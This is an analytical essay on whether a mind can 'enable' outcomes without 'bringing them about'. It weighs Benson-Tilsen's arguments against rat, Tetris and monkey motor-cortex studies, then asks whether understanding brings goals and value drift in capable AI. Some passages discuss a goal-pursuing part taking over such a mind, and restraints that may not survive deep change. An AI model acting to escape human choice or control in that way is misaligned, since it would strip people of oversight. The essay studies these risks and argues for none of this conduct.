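Benson-Tilsen suggests looking at the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that people depend on for perception, planning and skilled movement. He conjectures that evolution put the cortex, or much of it, under strong pressure towards purer enabling. Evolution would have produced general sources of competence that do not override an animal's goals, rather than giving the cortex fixed targets. These sources would work together to affect the world only as much as the situation requires.

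If the cortex has no goals, a person's goals must come from somewhere else. Benson-Tilsen (2022), in *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?*, offers a hypothesis. Babies are born with reflexes, hunger, an aversion to pain and an interest in faces, but without most of what adults call values. As they grow up, they interpret their own past behaviour as though a coherent agent had been trying to achieve something, then adopt whatever that agent seems to have wanted and pursue it more deliberately than before. The new goal changes how they behave, which gives them more behaviour to interpret. They may also adopt goals by interpreting what parents and leaders do.

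This could explain how evolution produced fairly coherent agents even though it can't build a concept such as "avoiding death" directly into a brain. But evolution can make pain, illness and being trapped unpleasant. A person who notices that she avoids all of these may conclude that she wants to avoid death, which resembles an extreme version of each.

Some of the evidence he mentions comes from studies of persuasion. People are much more likely to put a big ugly sign in their front yard if someone has previously asked them to display a small one with a similar message. On his hypothesis, they take their earlier agreement as evidence that the cause matters to them. But people who have done something good sometimes feel entitled to do something that conflicts with it. People may also accept the big sign just to look consistent. He suggests checking what they do when nobody is watching, since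 a value they have really adopted should still affect them. That test is imperfect, because people are often unsure whether anyone will find out.

A more basic problem is that any behaviour fits many goals. If Bea has entered rooms 1, 3 and 5, she might conclude that she likes odd numbers, or that she likes the sunny side of the corridor. Benson-Tilsen raises the same difficulty with snakes. Infants pay special attention to snakes without clearly fearing them, while perhaps 40% of adults say they are afraid of them. Adults may have interpreted their early attention as a sign of danger, but he asks why they didn't conclude that snakes are good to eat. Until somebody specifies how people choose among interpretations, the hypothesis is compatible with almost any adult value.

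Even if the hypothesis is true, it may not support the conjecture about the cortex. A commenter under Benson-Tilsen's essay traces a version of the conjecture to the book *On Intelligence*, in which the cortex makes plans purely by predicting. It builds a model of the person from her reflexes and earlier behaviour, and much of the time she does what the model predicts, though other parts of the brain sometimes override the prediction. On this account, the cortex has no fixed goals, but it is more like a planner whose plans go ahead by default than the planner that never executes its plans.

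Studies of movement also complicate the idea that the cortex mainly enables action. *Cortical sculpting of a rhythmic motor program* (2025) contrasts two models of how the motor cortex contributes to walking. In one it drives the muscles, and in the other it adjusts a rhythm that lower parts of the nervous system generate. The researchers recorded 5,596 neurons in three mice as the animals stepped over obstacles, and they favour the second model. In that model the cortex has a supporting role, but it does more than enable movement, because a signal that lifts a paw over an obstacle helps determine where the paw goes.

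Three older experiments provide more direct evidence about whether minds prepare and act with separate processes. They studied rats in mazes, people playing Tetris, and monkeys waiting to reach for a target. None was designed to test Benson-Tilsen's distinction.

### Rats that had already learned the maze

In the early twentieth century, many psychologists thought that learning strengthens the link between a stimulus and a response. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013) describes their favourite comparison, a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing ones. On this view, a rat that learns a maze only becomes more likely to turn the right way at each junction, and doesn't acquire knowledge that it might or might not use.

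In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tested this with three groups of hungry rats in a maze of 14 T-shaped junctions. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook summary of the experiment, explains that each rat had one trial a day. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and the third found food only from day 11 onwards. On day 12, this third group performed as well as the group that had found food every day.

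By then, the always-fed rats had received 11 rewards and the late-fed rats only one. If each reward had strengthened the correct turns a little, the late-fed rats should have been far behind. Tolman and Honzik concluded that these rats had learned the layout without food but had no reason to use it until food appeared. This became known as latent learning.

The experiment largely supports the distinction between enabling and bringing about, since the early trials made good performance possible mostly without producing it. The separation was incomplete, however. Ormrod (2008) notes that the unfed rats improved somewhat even without food, so some of what they learned was already affecting how they ran. Ormrod also notes that the late-fed rats later did better than the always-fed ones, which suggests their earlier trials were not wasted.

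The unfed rats may also have been rewarded. Someone took each rat out of the maze after a trial, and a rat may well prefer its home cage to a maze with no food. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks published between 1948 and 2004. Jensen criticises the common assertions that the experiments prove unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement, and that behavioural theories can't explain the results.

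What made the rats learn the route matters less for enabling than for the history of psychology. Even if leaving the maze was enough of a reward for them to learn it, they did not run it nearly as well as they could until there was food.

The gap does not show that the rats learned and ran using separate processes. Food may simply have made them more willing to do what they were already doing. Tolman later described rats as having "cognitive maps". Readers usually take this to mean that rats store an internal representation of their surroundings, which sounds like the product of a separate mapping process, but *Re-charting Tolman's cognitive maps* argues that this reading imposes later psychologists' ideas on Tolman.

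The rats also had to walk through the maze to learn it, so their learning wasn't pure enabling in Benson-Tilsen's sense. The experiment tested only one use of what they had learned. To show that the early trials helped with many goals, researchers would have to put water in one place and a mate in another, and check that rats with the same experience could find whichever they wanted.

### Moves that help a player think

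The rats learned by acting, and people often do too, as when a cuber tries turns to see what happens. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio studied something similar in the video game Tetris in 1994. In Tetris, shapes made of four squares fall one at a time, and the player rotates each shape and moves it sideways to fit it among those already at the bottom.

Kirsh and Maglio recorded the key presses of Tetris players with different levels of skill. Players often rotated shapes more than necessary, which they would not have done if they had first worked out where a shape should go and then pressed only the keys needed to put it there. Some rotated a shape while it was still only partly visible at the top of the screen, which helped them identify it sooner. Others moved a shape to the side wall and back before dropping it, apparently to check which column it was in.

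Kirsh and Maglio called these "epistemic actions", which give the player information that is hidden or hard to work out mentally, and distinguished them from "pragmatic actions", which bring the player physically closer to the goal. They estimated that rotating a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds (100 for the rotation and 200 to select the button), while imagining the same rotation takes about 1,000.

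The tree definition handles this case better than it handles the cuber's, because a falling shape imposes a deadline. A player who identifies the shape half a second sooner can knowingly put it in places she would otherwise have thought of too late. The extra rotation therefore gives her an ability she could not have gained by waiting, before she has settled where the shape will land.

The study would support the idea of separate micro-realms only if it showed that players use different processes for the two kinds of action, and its findings suggest that they don't. A player uses the same finger, key and falling shape whether she is trying to see how the shape looks or to put it in position. A single press can do both if the new orientation turns out to be the one she needs. The two kinds of action differ in how they help her, and somebody watching a single key press often can't tell which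 kind it is.

This is good evidence that preparing and acting can differ in function, but it also suggests that we can't find the difference by looking at which parts of a mind are active. It weakens the link between enabling and thinking too, because some of the players' preparation took place on the screen rather than in their heads, and was faster for that reason.

### Brain activity that cancels out

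The monkey experiments concern preparation on a much smaller scale. When a monkey knows where it will reach but has to wait for a cue, neurons in its motor cortex change their firing in ways that depend on the coming movement. Neuroscientists have long wondered how the arm stays still during this wait, since many of these neurons belong to areas that send signals to the spinal cord.

*Cortical Preparatory Activity* (Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues, 2010) discusses two explanations of the brain activity that precedes a movement. The common assumption is that this preparatory activity is a weaker version of the activity that produces the movement, too weak to trigger it. The alternative is that preparation puts the motor cortex into a suitable starting state, from which the movement unfolds. Preparing and moving are different kinds of activity only under the second explanation.

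In 2014, Matthew Kaufman and three colleagues proposed how strong preparatory activity in the brain could occur without activating the muscles. *Cortical activity in the null space* (Lebedev, 2017) describes their experiment. Monkeys reached from a central point to targets along straight or curved paths. They could see the target during a delay but had to wait for a trigger before moving. The researchers recorded groups of neurons in the primary motor cortex and the neighbouring dorsal premotor cortex, and found that the changes in firing during the delay largely cancelled out.

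In a simplified example with invented figures, a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' firing rates and stays still as long as the sum is 40. If one rate rises and the other falls by the same amount, the changes cancel and the muscle stays still.

| What the monkey is doing | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Preparing to reach left | 30 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
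| Preparing to reach right | 10 | 30 | 40 | −20 |
| Reaching left | 45 | 25 | 70 | 20 |

Preparation changes only the difference between the neurons, so the muscle doesn't respond. The difference can still carry information about which movement comes next. More generally, if r is the list of firing rates and W is the table of weights that turns them into muscle activity, a change Δr has no effect on the muscles when

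W Δr = 0

All the changes that satisfy this equation make up the "null space" of W. There are usually many of them, because there are far more neurons than muscles. Researchers call activity in the null space "output-null" and activity that reaches the muscles "output-potent".

The preparatory activity would count as enabling only if it helped with the movement, did not cause it, and left the monkey able to do something else. There is evidence for the first two conditions. *The equilibrium point hypothesis revisited* (2026), a review of theories of motor control, cites findings that firing becomes less variable during preparation and settles towards patterns that predict faster reactions. It also accepts that the 2014 result shows how a brain can specify a movement in detail while withholding it.

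The experiment gives much weaker evidence that the monkey could still choose a different movement. The monkey already knows the target and will almost certainly reach for it when the signal comes, and the delay shows only that the movement can wait. The prepared pattern is also specific to one reach, so it resembles Al unlocking only door 1 while Bea stands in front of it, about to walk in.

*Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex* (2018) tested whether these patterns came from the delay itself, during which the monkeys might have been suppressing a movement. It compared reaches after an imposed delay with reaches that monkeys started when they liked and with fast, almost automatic ones. The same preparatory patterns occurred in all three. In the automatic reaches, they came only a few tens of milliseconds before the patterns that accompany movement.

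This supports the view that preparation is a real stage of moving, but makes it look less like planning a house. The study concludes that preparation need not involve slow or high-level planning, and more likely just sets up the networks that will produce the movement. Benson-Tilsen's examples mostly involve working out what to do. Every reach, even an automatic one, includes this preparation, so it is more like the first part of taking a step than like the planning in those examples.

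Purely preparatory activity also doesn't arise automatically. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* (2021) describes a model of a brain circuit that prepares movements as efficiently as possible. Early in preparation, some of its activity strays outside the null space, and the simulated hand drifts unless another mechanism blocks the signal. Penalising premature movement allowed the circuit to prepare quickly without drifting, but it needed continuous feedback. If real brains work like this, evolution would have had to select specifically for preparation that doesn't cause movement, which is at least compatible with the pressure Benson-Tilsen imagines.

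### Challenges to the monkey results

Later researchers have questioned how widely the cancelling explanation applies. Lebedev argued that it seems to contradict some earlier recordings. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, found a different mechanism in monkeys tracking a moving target with their eyes. In the part of the cortex they studied, preparatory firing predicted the eye movement, which is evidence against the cancelling explanation there.

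The researchers propose that this brain area works like a volume control, with the eye's response equal to the target's motion multiplied by a gain. While the target is still, its motion is zero, so raising the gain from 1 to 3 produces no movement. If the target then moves at 10 units, the response is 30 instead of 10. The monkey has prepared without moving, even though its preparatory activity did not cancel out. The result counts against cancellation as the explanation of how brains separate preparing from moving, but not against the separation itself.

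*Somatosensory input drives membrane potential dynamics in motor cortex* (2026) reports recordings from 44 neurons in the motor cortex of mice, and suggests that some of the activity before a visible movement is feedback from muscles that have already begun to contract. Researchers would then have mistaken an early result of moving for preparation. The study presents this explanation as compatible with the older one, and muscle feedback can't easily explain activity in a monkey that holds still through a delay. But the study shows that whether activity comes before a movement depends on whether the movement is taken to start when muscles contract or when the body visibly moves.

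*Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* (2024) extended the original finding by applying the same kind of analysis to many brain regions in mice that licked a spout to report a visual change. It found that activity switched between separate patterns around the time of the movement in regions well beyond the motor cortex. *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024), a review of the field, treats activity that doesn't directly drive the muscles as essential to the computation.

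Even with the challenges to it, this research is the best evidence that a brain can prepare an action without starting it. It offers little support for separate micro-realms, because the same neurons take part in preparing and moving, and only the pattern of activity across them changes. Removing the "preparing" neurons from a monkey's motor cortex would also remove much of its ability to move.

### Where the boundary would go

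These experiments bear on three of Benson-Tilsen's reasons for doubting his distinction. One is that enabling may just be bringing things about inside the mind, and nobody can separate that from bringing things about outside it. The Tetris players support this doubt, because rotating a piece on the screen can do the same job as imagining the rotation. Similarly, a sailor's pencil marks on a chart can do the same job as her memory.

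But the distinction between enabling and bringing about does not need a boundary around the mind, since Al enables Bea by turning a key, which is an external act. Doubt about that boundary does defeat the idea that enabling is thinking and bringing about is acting. It is also a problem for *pure* enabling, which requires us to say which effects fall outside a micro-realm.

The null space suggests a way to say this without referring to inside and outside. Activity is null or potent only relative to something that receives it, such as a set of muscles. Kaufman and his colleagues found evidence of the same mechanism between the premotor and the primary motor cortex, both inside the skull. So we could ask whether an activity affects a particular recipient, rather than whether it is mental. For example, a thought could affect the next thought without affecting the hands.

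Another doubt is that important activity always draws on many areas at once, so there is no single area in which an activity could be purely enabling. Brain research supports this even for simple movements. Israely, Ninou and colleagues (2025), in *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation*, found that the cerebellum, a separate structure at the back of the brain, influences how the cortex prepares. Designing a telescope involves far more, including optics, metalwork and fundraising.

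Even if minds mix preparation with action, there is still a difference between what an activity settles and what it leaves open. A telescope's designer may use every faculty she has and still leave astronomers to decide where to point it. The doubt about separate processes is more damaging to the idea of pure enabling on a large scale, because an activity that draws on many areas is likely to have effects in many of them. The designer, for example, will have spent the money and used up the glass. Pure enabling may occur in the half-second before a monkey moves, but that is no reason to expect it in a years-long research project.

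The remaining doubt, which is harder to answer, comes from Benson-Tilsen's suggestion that enabling and bringing about are properties of mental activity in a context, not of single mental elements. When the rates of the two neurons in the table change from 20 and 20 to 30 and 10, a muscle that responds to their sum does nothing. If the muscle responded only to the first neuron, the same change would move the arm. Nobody could tell which would happen by studying the two neurons without their connections.

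*Are there cognitive realms?* makes a related point about programs. Some programmers follow the rule that a function must never alter the data it receives. In a program written that way, a function that does alter its data will confuse people and break things, although it might work well elsewhere. Similarly, whether an element suits a mind depends on the other elements already there.

The rats may be the clearest case. On day 10, a late-fed rat's knowledge of the maze had only a small effect on how it ran. On day 12, because it had found food there once, the rat was using the same knowledge to reach food. Someone who inspected that knowledge on day 10 could correctly have classified it as harmless preparation, but the classification would have been wrong two days later.

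Someone who hopes to build a mind that enables without bringing much about can't just assemble it from parts that only enable, because whether a part only enables depends on what the rest of the mind does with it. Benson-Tilsen concludes that there is no easy way to select for enabling without understanding the mind as a whole. The neuroscientists could identify output-null activity only because they had also recorded the movements and knew which output to look at.

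## Whether a mind can gain understanding without gaining goals

Suppose somebody did understand minds well enough to select for enabling, and built one that produced knowledge for other people to use and did little else. Benson-Tilsen has a reason to doubt that it would stay that way. Spelled out in steps, the argument in his 2022 essay is:

1. New understanding is a main source of enabling.
2. New understanding requires agency or creates it.
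3. Agency is a main source of bringing about.
4. So a mind that enables a great deal will also bring a great deal about.

Most of the other doubts on his list are reasons to suspect that enabling an outcome and bringing it about are the same activity. According to this argument, the two differ, but a mind can't do a lot of one without doing a lot of the other. The tree definition doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't limit what else an enabler brings about.

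The third premise is close to true by definition, since agency means coherent action towards goals. The first leaves out simpler kinds of enabling, such as Al opening a door with a key he already has, which takes no new ideas. The conclusion therefore applies only to minds that enable by discovering things, which are also the ones that could enable the most. The second premise is the doubtful one, and Benson-Tilsen says only that it might be true.

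### Knowledge that the rest of the mind cannot check

One of Benson-Tilsen's reasons for the second premise is that the parts of an idea constrain one another. For example, some strategies in team sports consist entirely of players responding to each other, so a team can't use them unless some players influence where others go. But a computer sorting a list also controls the numbers in it, and he accepts that this kind of control may involve no values.

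He deliberately uses "values" to cover almost any way one thing controls another. The second premise is easy to accept in that sense but no longer supports the conclusion, because sorting a list doesn't give a computer any tendency to change the world. To support the conclusion, we would need a reason to think that understanding brings goals and not merely control.

Another of his reasons comes closer. The part of a mind that understands a subject has to pass on predictions, plans or recommendations to parts that don't, and those parts can't tell whether what they receive is neutral. They are like a traveller who can't read Greek and has a friend translate the menu. If the friend leaves out the dishes he dislikes, the traveller will choose from the rest without knowing that anything is missing.

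A mind can check some of its knowledge by rediscovering it. It could work out Kirchhoff's laws, which describe currents and voltages in a circuit, by measuring circuits or by reasoning about electrons. Benson-Tilsen replies that this takes a lot of work, and that spot checks may leave some choices open. For example, two translations of a menu can both be accurate even though one makes the fish sound much nicer.

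This shows that understanding can influence a mind without the mind noticing, but not that the influence has a direction. If the friend's omissions are random, the traveller gets a worse choice of dinner, but nobody has steered her towards a particular dish. The translation involves agency only if something makes the omissions consistently favour the same result.

Understanding sought for one goal also helps with others. The scientists who first studied radioactive materials were curious about the world and hoped for abundant energy, but their discoveries made nuclear weapons possible. The people who built those weapons, in the Manhattan Project and at the Soviet laboratory KB-11, also relied on methods of thinking that earlier mathematicians and engineers had developed for more peaceful purposes.

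The history of nuclear physics is a good reason to doubt that enabling is safe, but it gives the second premise less support. The physicists' discoveries made existing agents more powerful, but did not create the governments that wanted bombs. Similarly, if a mind already has several goals, what it learns for one may help it with the others, but that doesn't explain how a mind with no goals would get any.

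### Where new understanding comes from

Benson-Tilsen also argues that nothing counts as understanding without a mind to use it. A computer that simulates a coffee cup in three dimensions has a kind of knowledge about the cup, but the simulation alone doesn't help anyone pick the cup up, talk about it or tell it from a bowl. Some understanding uses the whole mind. The advice to try an easier related question is useless to anything that can't ask questions and see how the answers relate. When Alice sees Bob taking short steps with his eyes closed and his arms up, she makes sense of it by imagining how she would walk with her eyes closed.

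Understanding is also rarely complete. Someone who knows what a promise is may still have to work out whether she can make one to a person who has died. Benson-Tilsen thinks that extending an idea to new cases requires investigation, which requires agency. He concludes that new understanding always comes with agency.

But he concedes that the agency need not be new. A person who has an idea and absorbs it is roughly the same agent afterwards. Understanding has to bring new agency with it only if it arrives faster than existing agents can absorb it. This allows an enabler and a chooser to divide the work. A navigator can decide the purpose of a voyage and use an astronomer's tables to find her way, and the astronomer need not care where she goes. The arrangement fails if the astronomer produces tables faster than any navigator can learn to read them, because then either most of the tables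 go unused or someone who can read them has to steer.

People can also look for understanding indirectly, by running programs that search for solutions. Harder problems require more understanding that isn't in the problem statement. A program that has solved a thousand unrelated puzzles can probably solve more, because it probably uses a general method, which is simpler than a thousand separate tricks. Benson-Tilsen adds that anything that can keep finding understanding almost without limit is a mind, and that minds have agency. The inference to a general method is plausible, but the last step assumes what the argument is meant to show.

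Benson-Tilsen (2023) later gave a better reason for that step. To gain a lot of new understanding, a mind has to investigate unfamiliar things on its own, which may be inseparable from agency. He asks what sort of thing would discover the idea of truth in general as a topic worth investigating. An agent free to explore any subject would come across it, because the idea is useful for almost every purpose. He asks how else it could be discovered, and doesn't suggest any other way.

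Research does seem to require goals, though perhaps not goals about everything. Somebody who investigates a disease has to choose a question, find equipment, notice when an approach is failing and try another, all of which is coherent action towards a goal. But that goal may be only to find something out. An entomologist can study beetles with determination for forty years without having plans for the rest of the world. Even a researcher with such a narrow goal wants funding, though, and a very capable mind might be able to get a great deal of it.

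Benson-Tilsen also suggests that a mind could gain a lot of understanding with little agency, and that a little strategic thinking could then turn it into something that optimises the whole world. He compares the knowledge to dry wood in a forest, which burns once there is a spark. If one part of the mind began to pursue a long-term goal, it could use all the knowledge in the other parts. By assumption, the other parts don't push strongly for any goal, so they seem unlikely to resist.

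That last inference is hasty, because a mind that brings about little as a whole can still contain parts that firmly block takeovers. But those parts would need to understand how takeovers work, and Benson-Tilsen points out that this knowledge would also be useful to anything attempting one. He admits that the argument is far from conclusive.

### Drifting values or internal conflict

New understanding can also affect the goals an agent already has, because an agent's values depend on how it describes the world, and new understanding can change that description. Suppose villagers have always condemned theft, by which they mean taking something so that its owner no longer has it. Then somebody brings a photocopier, and one villager copies a book that another wrote to sell. The old rule doesn't settle whether this is theft, so they have to extend it, and they could reasonably extend it in more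 than one way.

Benson-Tilsen thinks this creates a dilemma. If an agent completely absorbs new understanding, its values shift. If it hardly absorbs the understanding, the understanding comes with a second agent that conflicts with the first. An agent that wants a lot of new understanding must therefore accept a lot of value drift or a lot of conflict. He calls the resulting pressure a "value drive".

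His example of conflict is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. In principle it can find any new understanding. But running it doesn't make the programmer understand what it finds, and some of what it finds may amount to an agent with aims opposed to hers.

Both halves of the dilemma have exceptions. *Endo-, Dia-, Para-, and Ecto-systemic Novelty* sorts new understanding by whether it fits into a mind's existing system, shifts the whole system, forms a parallel system, or remains outside. A taxi driver who learns the name of a new street absorbs it completely without any change in what she wants. Drift is a danger mainly when new understanding shifts the whole system, as the theory of evolution did for many people's view of their place in nature.

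When new understanding changes how someone acts, the change is not always a loss. Someone who learns that fish feel pain may give up fishing because she never wanted to hurt anything. Her behaviour has changed a great deal, but she could reasonably say that she is now following her old values better. "Drift" covers both her case and that of a person who comes to enjoy cruelty, so a defender of the argument would have to say how often new understanding leads to each.

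People often use knowledge they haven't absorbed. Benson-Tilsen himself gives the example of a householder who hires a plumber and so benefits from an understanding of pipes that she doesn't have. The plumber is a separate agent with her own goals, but they rarely conflict much with the householder's, partly because the householder can see whether the tap still drips. Conflict is more of a worry when the householder can't judge the result or can't dismiss the plumber.

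Benson-Tilsen offers two replies to his own argument. The first lets the old agent use the new understanding without forming opinions about the new possibilities it reveals. The agent would follow a recommendation only if the predicted consequences had a clear meaning in its old terms. A doctor who has never heard of bacteria can follow the advice to wash her hands if somebody tells her that fewer patients will die, because she already knows what it means for a patient to die. She would ignore a recommendation whose benefits she could describe only with ideas she had not yet learned.

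A rule like this is sensible, but it could exclude some of the most valuable new possibilities if they make sense only in new terms. It also brings back the traveller's problem with the menu, because only someone who has the new understanding can translate the consequences into the old terms. The doctor can count deaths afterwards, but she can't easily check whether the translator mentioned every consequence she would have cared about.

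He thinks his second reply is probably the right one. He argues that it is desirable for an agent to gain understanding and make it its own, so human values must somehow be compatible with this. The main task in making AI systems safe would then be to integrate new understanding with what people already care about. He contrasts this with mechanism design, which aims for rules that produce good results even when agents want different things. He accepts that understanding changes values and wants the changes to be ones people would welcome, but he doesn't yet explain how to identify them.

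### Whether creativity can be switched off

Benson-Tilsen argued in January 2023 that a very capable mind could not easily learn what it needs and then stop, which might otherwise keep it from drifting further. If a mind understands far more than everyone around it, it can't have copied its understanding from them, so something in the mind must generate new understanding. That source probably won't stop when people want it to.

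Stopping the process that produced a mind is not enough to stop the mind from learning. Human evolution produced brains that can do science, but scientists could go on making discoveries even if genetic evolution stopped. Similarly, if engineers stopped training an AI system that had developed its own ways of learning, it would still have them.

Benson-Tilsen also thinks using knowledge is hard to separate from creating it. Chess players learn to bring their pieces out early, but in a particular position the best move may be one that blocks the player's own bishop and prevents an important plan of her opponent's. To see this, she has to work out what the general idea means for these pieces on these squares, and he thinks such work is a large part of creativity.

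The history of writing shows how the results can add up. A scribe who had no sign for a word could combine a sign for its general topic, such as a mouth, with a sign for another word that began with the same sound. He was only trying to record speech with the signs he had. Benson-Tilsen suggests that many small solutions like this produced new scripts over time, including an alphabet. He sees no clear line between using the old signs and inventing new ones.

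But the scribes' solutions accumulated only because other people kept and copied them. If somebody had smashed the tablets at the end of each day and nobody had remembered their contents, the scribes would still have been ingenious but no new script would have developed. So a mind could perhaps be creative within each task and then forget what it had worked out. Benson-Tilsen considers this possible but calls it "a delicate, probably unnatural carving".

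A commenter replied that neural networks already do this, since they discard a lot of their reasoning, which suggests that the separation is neither very delicate nor very unnatural. Benson-Tilsen answered that people do something crucial to their intelligence that language models don't do, even when the models perform the same task well. His answer is harder to defend now that language models are far more capable. But letting a model keep notes between sessions restores some of the accumulation.

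If a mind continues to be creative, it will make more and more outcomes reachable. Benson-Tilsen says that this "shades into" bringing outcomes about, but doing more of the first doesn't automatically lead to the second, just as proving ten times as many theorems doesn't lead a mathematician to start building bridges. Some further cause is needed, such as a growing need for resources, or effects like those of publishing the combination of every vault.

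Continuing change is a more direct threat to a designer who wants a mind to keep enabling. In 2024 Benson-Tilsen restated the problem without using the idea of enabling at all:

- A highly capable mind has a source of knowledge.
- That source involves deep change.
- A lot of deep change implies that many strong pursuits of goals are acting on everything in the mind.
- Nothing then lasts unless something makes it last.

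He uses "deep change" to mean change to whatever seemed fundamental about the mind. He doesn't count a program revising its probabilities as evidence comes in, because its way of revising them stays the same. If he is right, a designer who builds a mind that leaves decisions to other people can't assume it will keep doing so. She also has to know what would preserve that property while the rest of the mind changes.

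The third step, that deep change implies strong goals, is again the doubtful one, because it has no further support. Illness or grief can deeply change a person's outlook without any goal driving the change. But a weaker claim is enough for the conclusion. If a mind's basic workings keep changing, whatever the cause, there is little reason to expect a restraint built in at the start to survive by luck.

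### A mind that only understands

*Are there cognitive realms?* lists as one possibility a mind that takes no meaningful actions and "just understands stuff". Such a mind would refute the second premise, but Benson-Tilsen says he doesn't know whether this makes sense or is possible.

According to the same essay, every mind has limited computing resources, so it has to decide what to think about. Even a mind that only understands would have to choose between, for example, studying volcanoes and studying prime numbers, and to choose well it would need some standard of what is worth understanding. That standard looks like a goal, but it would be a goal about the mind's own thoughts, and pursuing it might determine very little outside the mind.

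A short post called *Steering as Dual to Learning* gives a more general reason to think that understanding can occur on its own. It describes learning as gaining mutual information with the world, and steering as using up that information. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in any of the eight rooms, and Bea looks through the windows until she sees it. She has gained 3 bits of information. If she then goes home, she has learned without steering. If she goes in and takes the prize, she has used the information to raise her chance of getting it from one in eight to certainty. She could not have used the information before she had it, so the post concludes that steering depends on learning, though learning can occur without steering.

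A reply under the post questions the second half. An agent can sometimes steer without observing anything, which engineers call open-loop control. Suppose Bea is blindfolded and could be standing outside any of the eight rooms. If she keeps walking towards room 1, the end wall will stop her outside it wherever she began, though she never learned where she was. Her starting point still determines how long she spends pushing against the wall, so the information about it isn't lost.

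The counterexample doesn't affect the relevant half of the claim, that learning can happen without steering. The reply also describes learning as a process in which a brain can start in any state and ends in one of a few that reflect the world. By Flint's definition, this makes a learner an optimising system whose target is its own beliefs, so even pure learning brings something about, though only in the learner.

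Whether this refutes the second premise depends on what counts as new understanding. A tide gauge collects a lot of information about the sea without steering anything, but nobody would say it understands tides. Benson-Tilsen's argument concerns the discovery of new concepts, such as the idea that the moon's gravity raises the tides. To discover that, somebody had to wonder what causes tides and keep looking for an answer. The post shows that taking in information doesn't require steering, but it doesn't show the same for research, in which the investigator steers her own attention and often her equipment.

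The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any kind of goal. If so, understanding doesn't determine which goals an agent has. But the thesis is only about agents, so it leaves open whether something could understand a great deal and have no goals. Both the thesis and Benson-Tilsen's second premise could be true, since understanding might always bring some goals without bringing any particular ones.

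*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) accepts that unusual combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible and asks which would last. It argues that among agents that improve themselves and compete, those whose goals favour intelligence, keeping options open and learning more about the world have an advantage. If that is right, a mind with understanding but no goals would be at a disadvantage, and the likely winners would try to increase what they are able to do as an end in itself. But this argument concerns minds that have to compete. People could maintain a mind that would never survive by itself, just as they keep seedless bananas common by planting them, though the bananas can't reproduce unaided.

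### Whether values can be separated from ability

Benson-Tilsen's *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) starts from the premise that people should want a highly capable mind to make a great deal possible for humans, and should want humans to have some way to determine its ultimate effects. This is the arrangement between Al and Bea on a very large scale, where the mind enables and people choose. It would be much easier to achieve if a designer could build the mind's abilities separately and leave its values to the people in charge.

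Benson-Tilsen doubts that human minds are organised this way. He gives the example of friendship, which consists partly of habits of attention. People notice a friend in the street more readily than someone they barely know, and this can revive a fading friendship. Activities that are better with the friend also bring the friend to mind. If a person lost all her knowledge of a friend and kept only a feeling of warmth when they met, the warmth would probably fade, because nothing would draw her back into their old ways of being together.

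So the value is made up of many memories, skills and habits, each of which helps to restore the others. Benson-Tilsen calls such values "diasystemic", meaning that they are spread across the other elements of a mind rather than separate from them. He allows that a person could make a value more separate by writing it down. A trusted note saying that someone is a good friend might be enough to guide her even if she had forgotten the rest.

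He asks whether this untidiness is only a result of how humans came about, and whether a better organised mind could keep its values separate from its ability to make things possible. He answers "Maybe!", but thinks some of the mixing may be unavoidable because of the blueberry example.

When a man reaches for blueberries, the circuits that control his hand work as they do because of the hand's shape. His visual system has learned to pick out blueberries, and his spatial memory keeps track of where the nearest ones are. These abilities help him form the value as well as carry it out, so the value doesn't simply lie deeper in the brain. To like blueberries he has to know what they are, and he learned that by handling them. He could have learned it with different hands, but he needed something that did their job. A value has to be about something, and a mind can't refer to a thing without some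 way of finding and investigating it.

Both examples show that a person can't value a friend or a fruit without understanding a good deal about it. The argument from understanding to agency depends on the reverse claim, that nobody can understand something without coming to have goals about it. A botanist who is allergic to blueberries may know far more about them than Benson-Tilsen does and never want to eat one. The examples do suggest that removing a value from a finished mind could damage its abilities, because the same memories and skills make up both. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to remove the goals from a humanlike mind, but less of one for someone who builds the abilities without those goals from the start.

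Another example in the 2025 essay gives more reason to think that a mind can gain understanding without gaining goals. People who value parliamentary government want a parliament to decide new questions, but they need not have an opinion about next century's budget. Benson-Tilsen compares this value to a table, which supports and constrains the things resting on it without being part of them. A mind with a similar value could let people decide what it does, including about possibilities that nobody had thought of when they built it.

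Such a value still has to keep up with new understanding. If a parliament can't understand a powerful new technology, the people who can may gain enough control to ignore the parliament. Benson-Tilsen thinks the danger is greater with a new way of thinking, because the parliament couldn't ban it without being able to recognise it. So the choosers can't leave all the understanding to the enabler and only make the decisions, since after enough discoveries they would no longer know what they were deciding.
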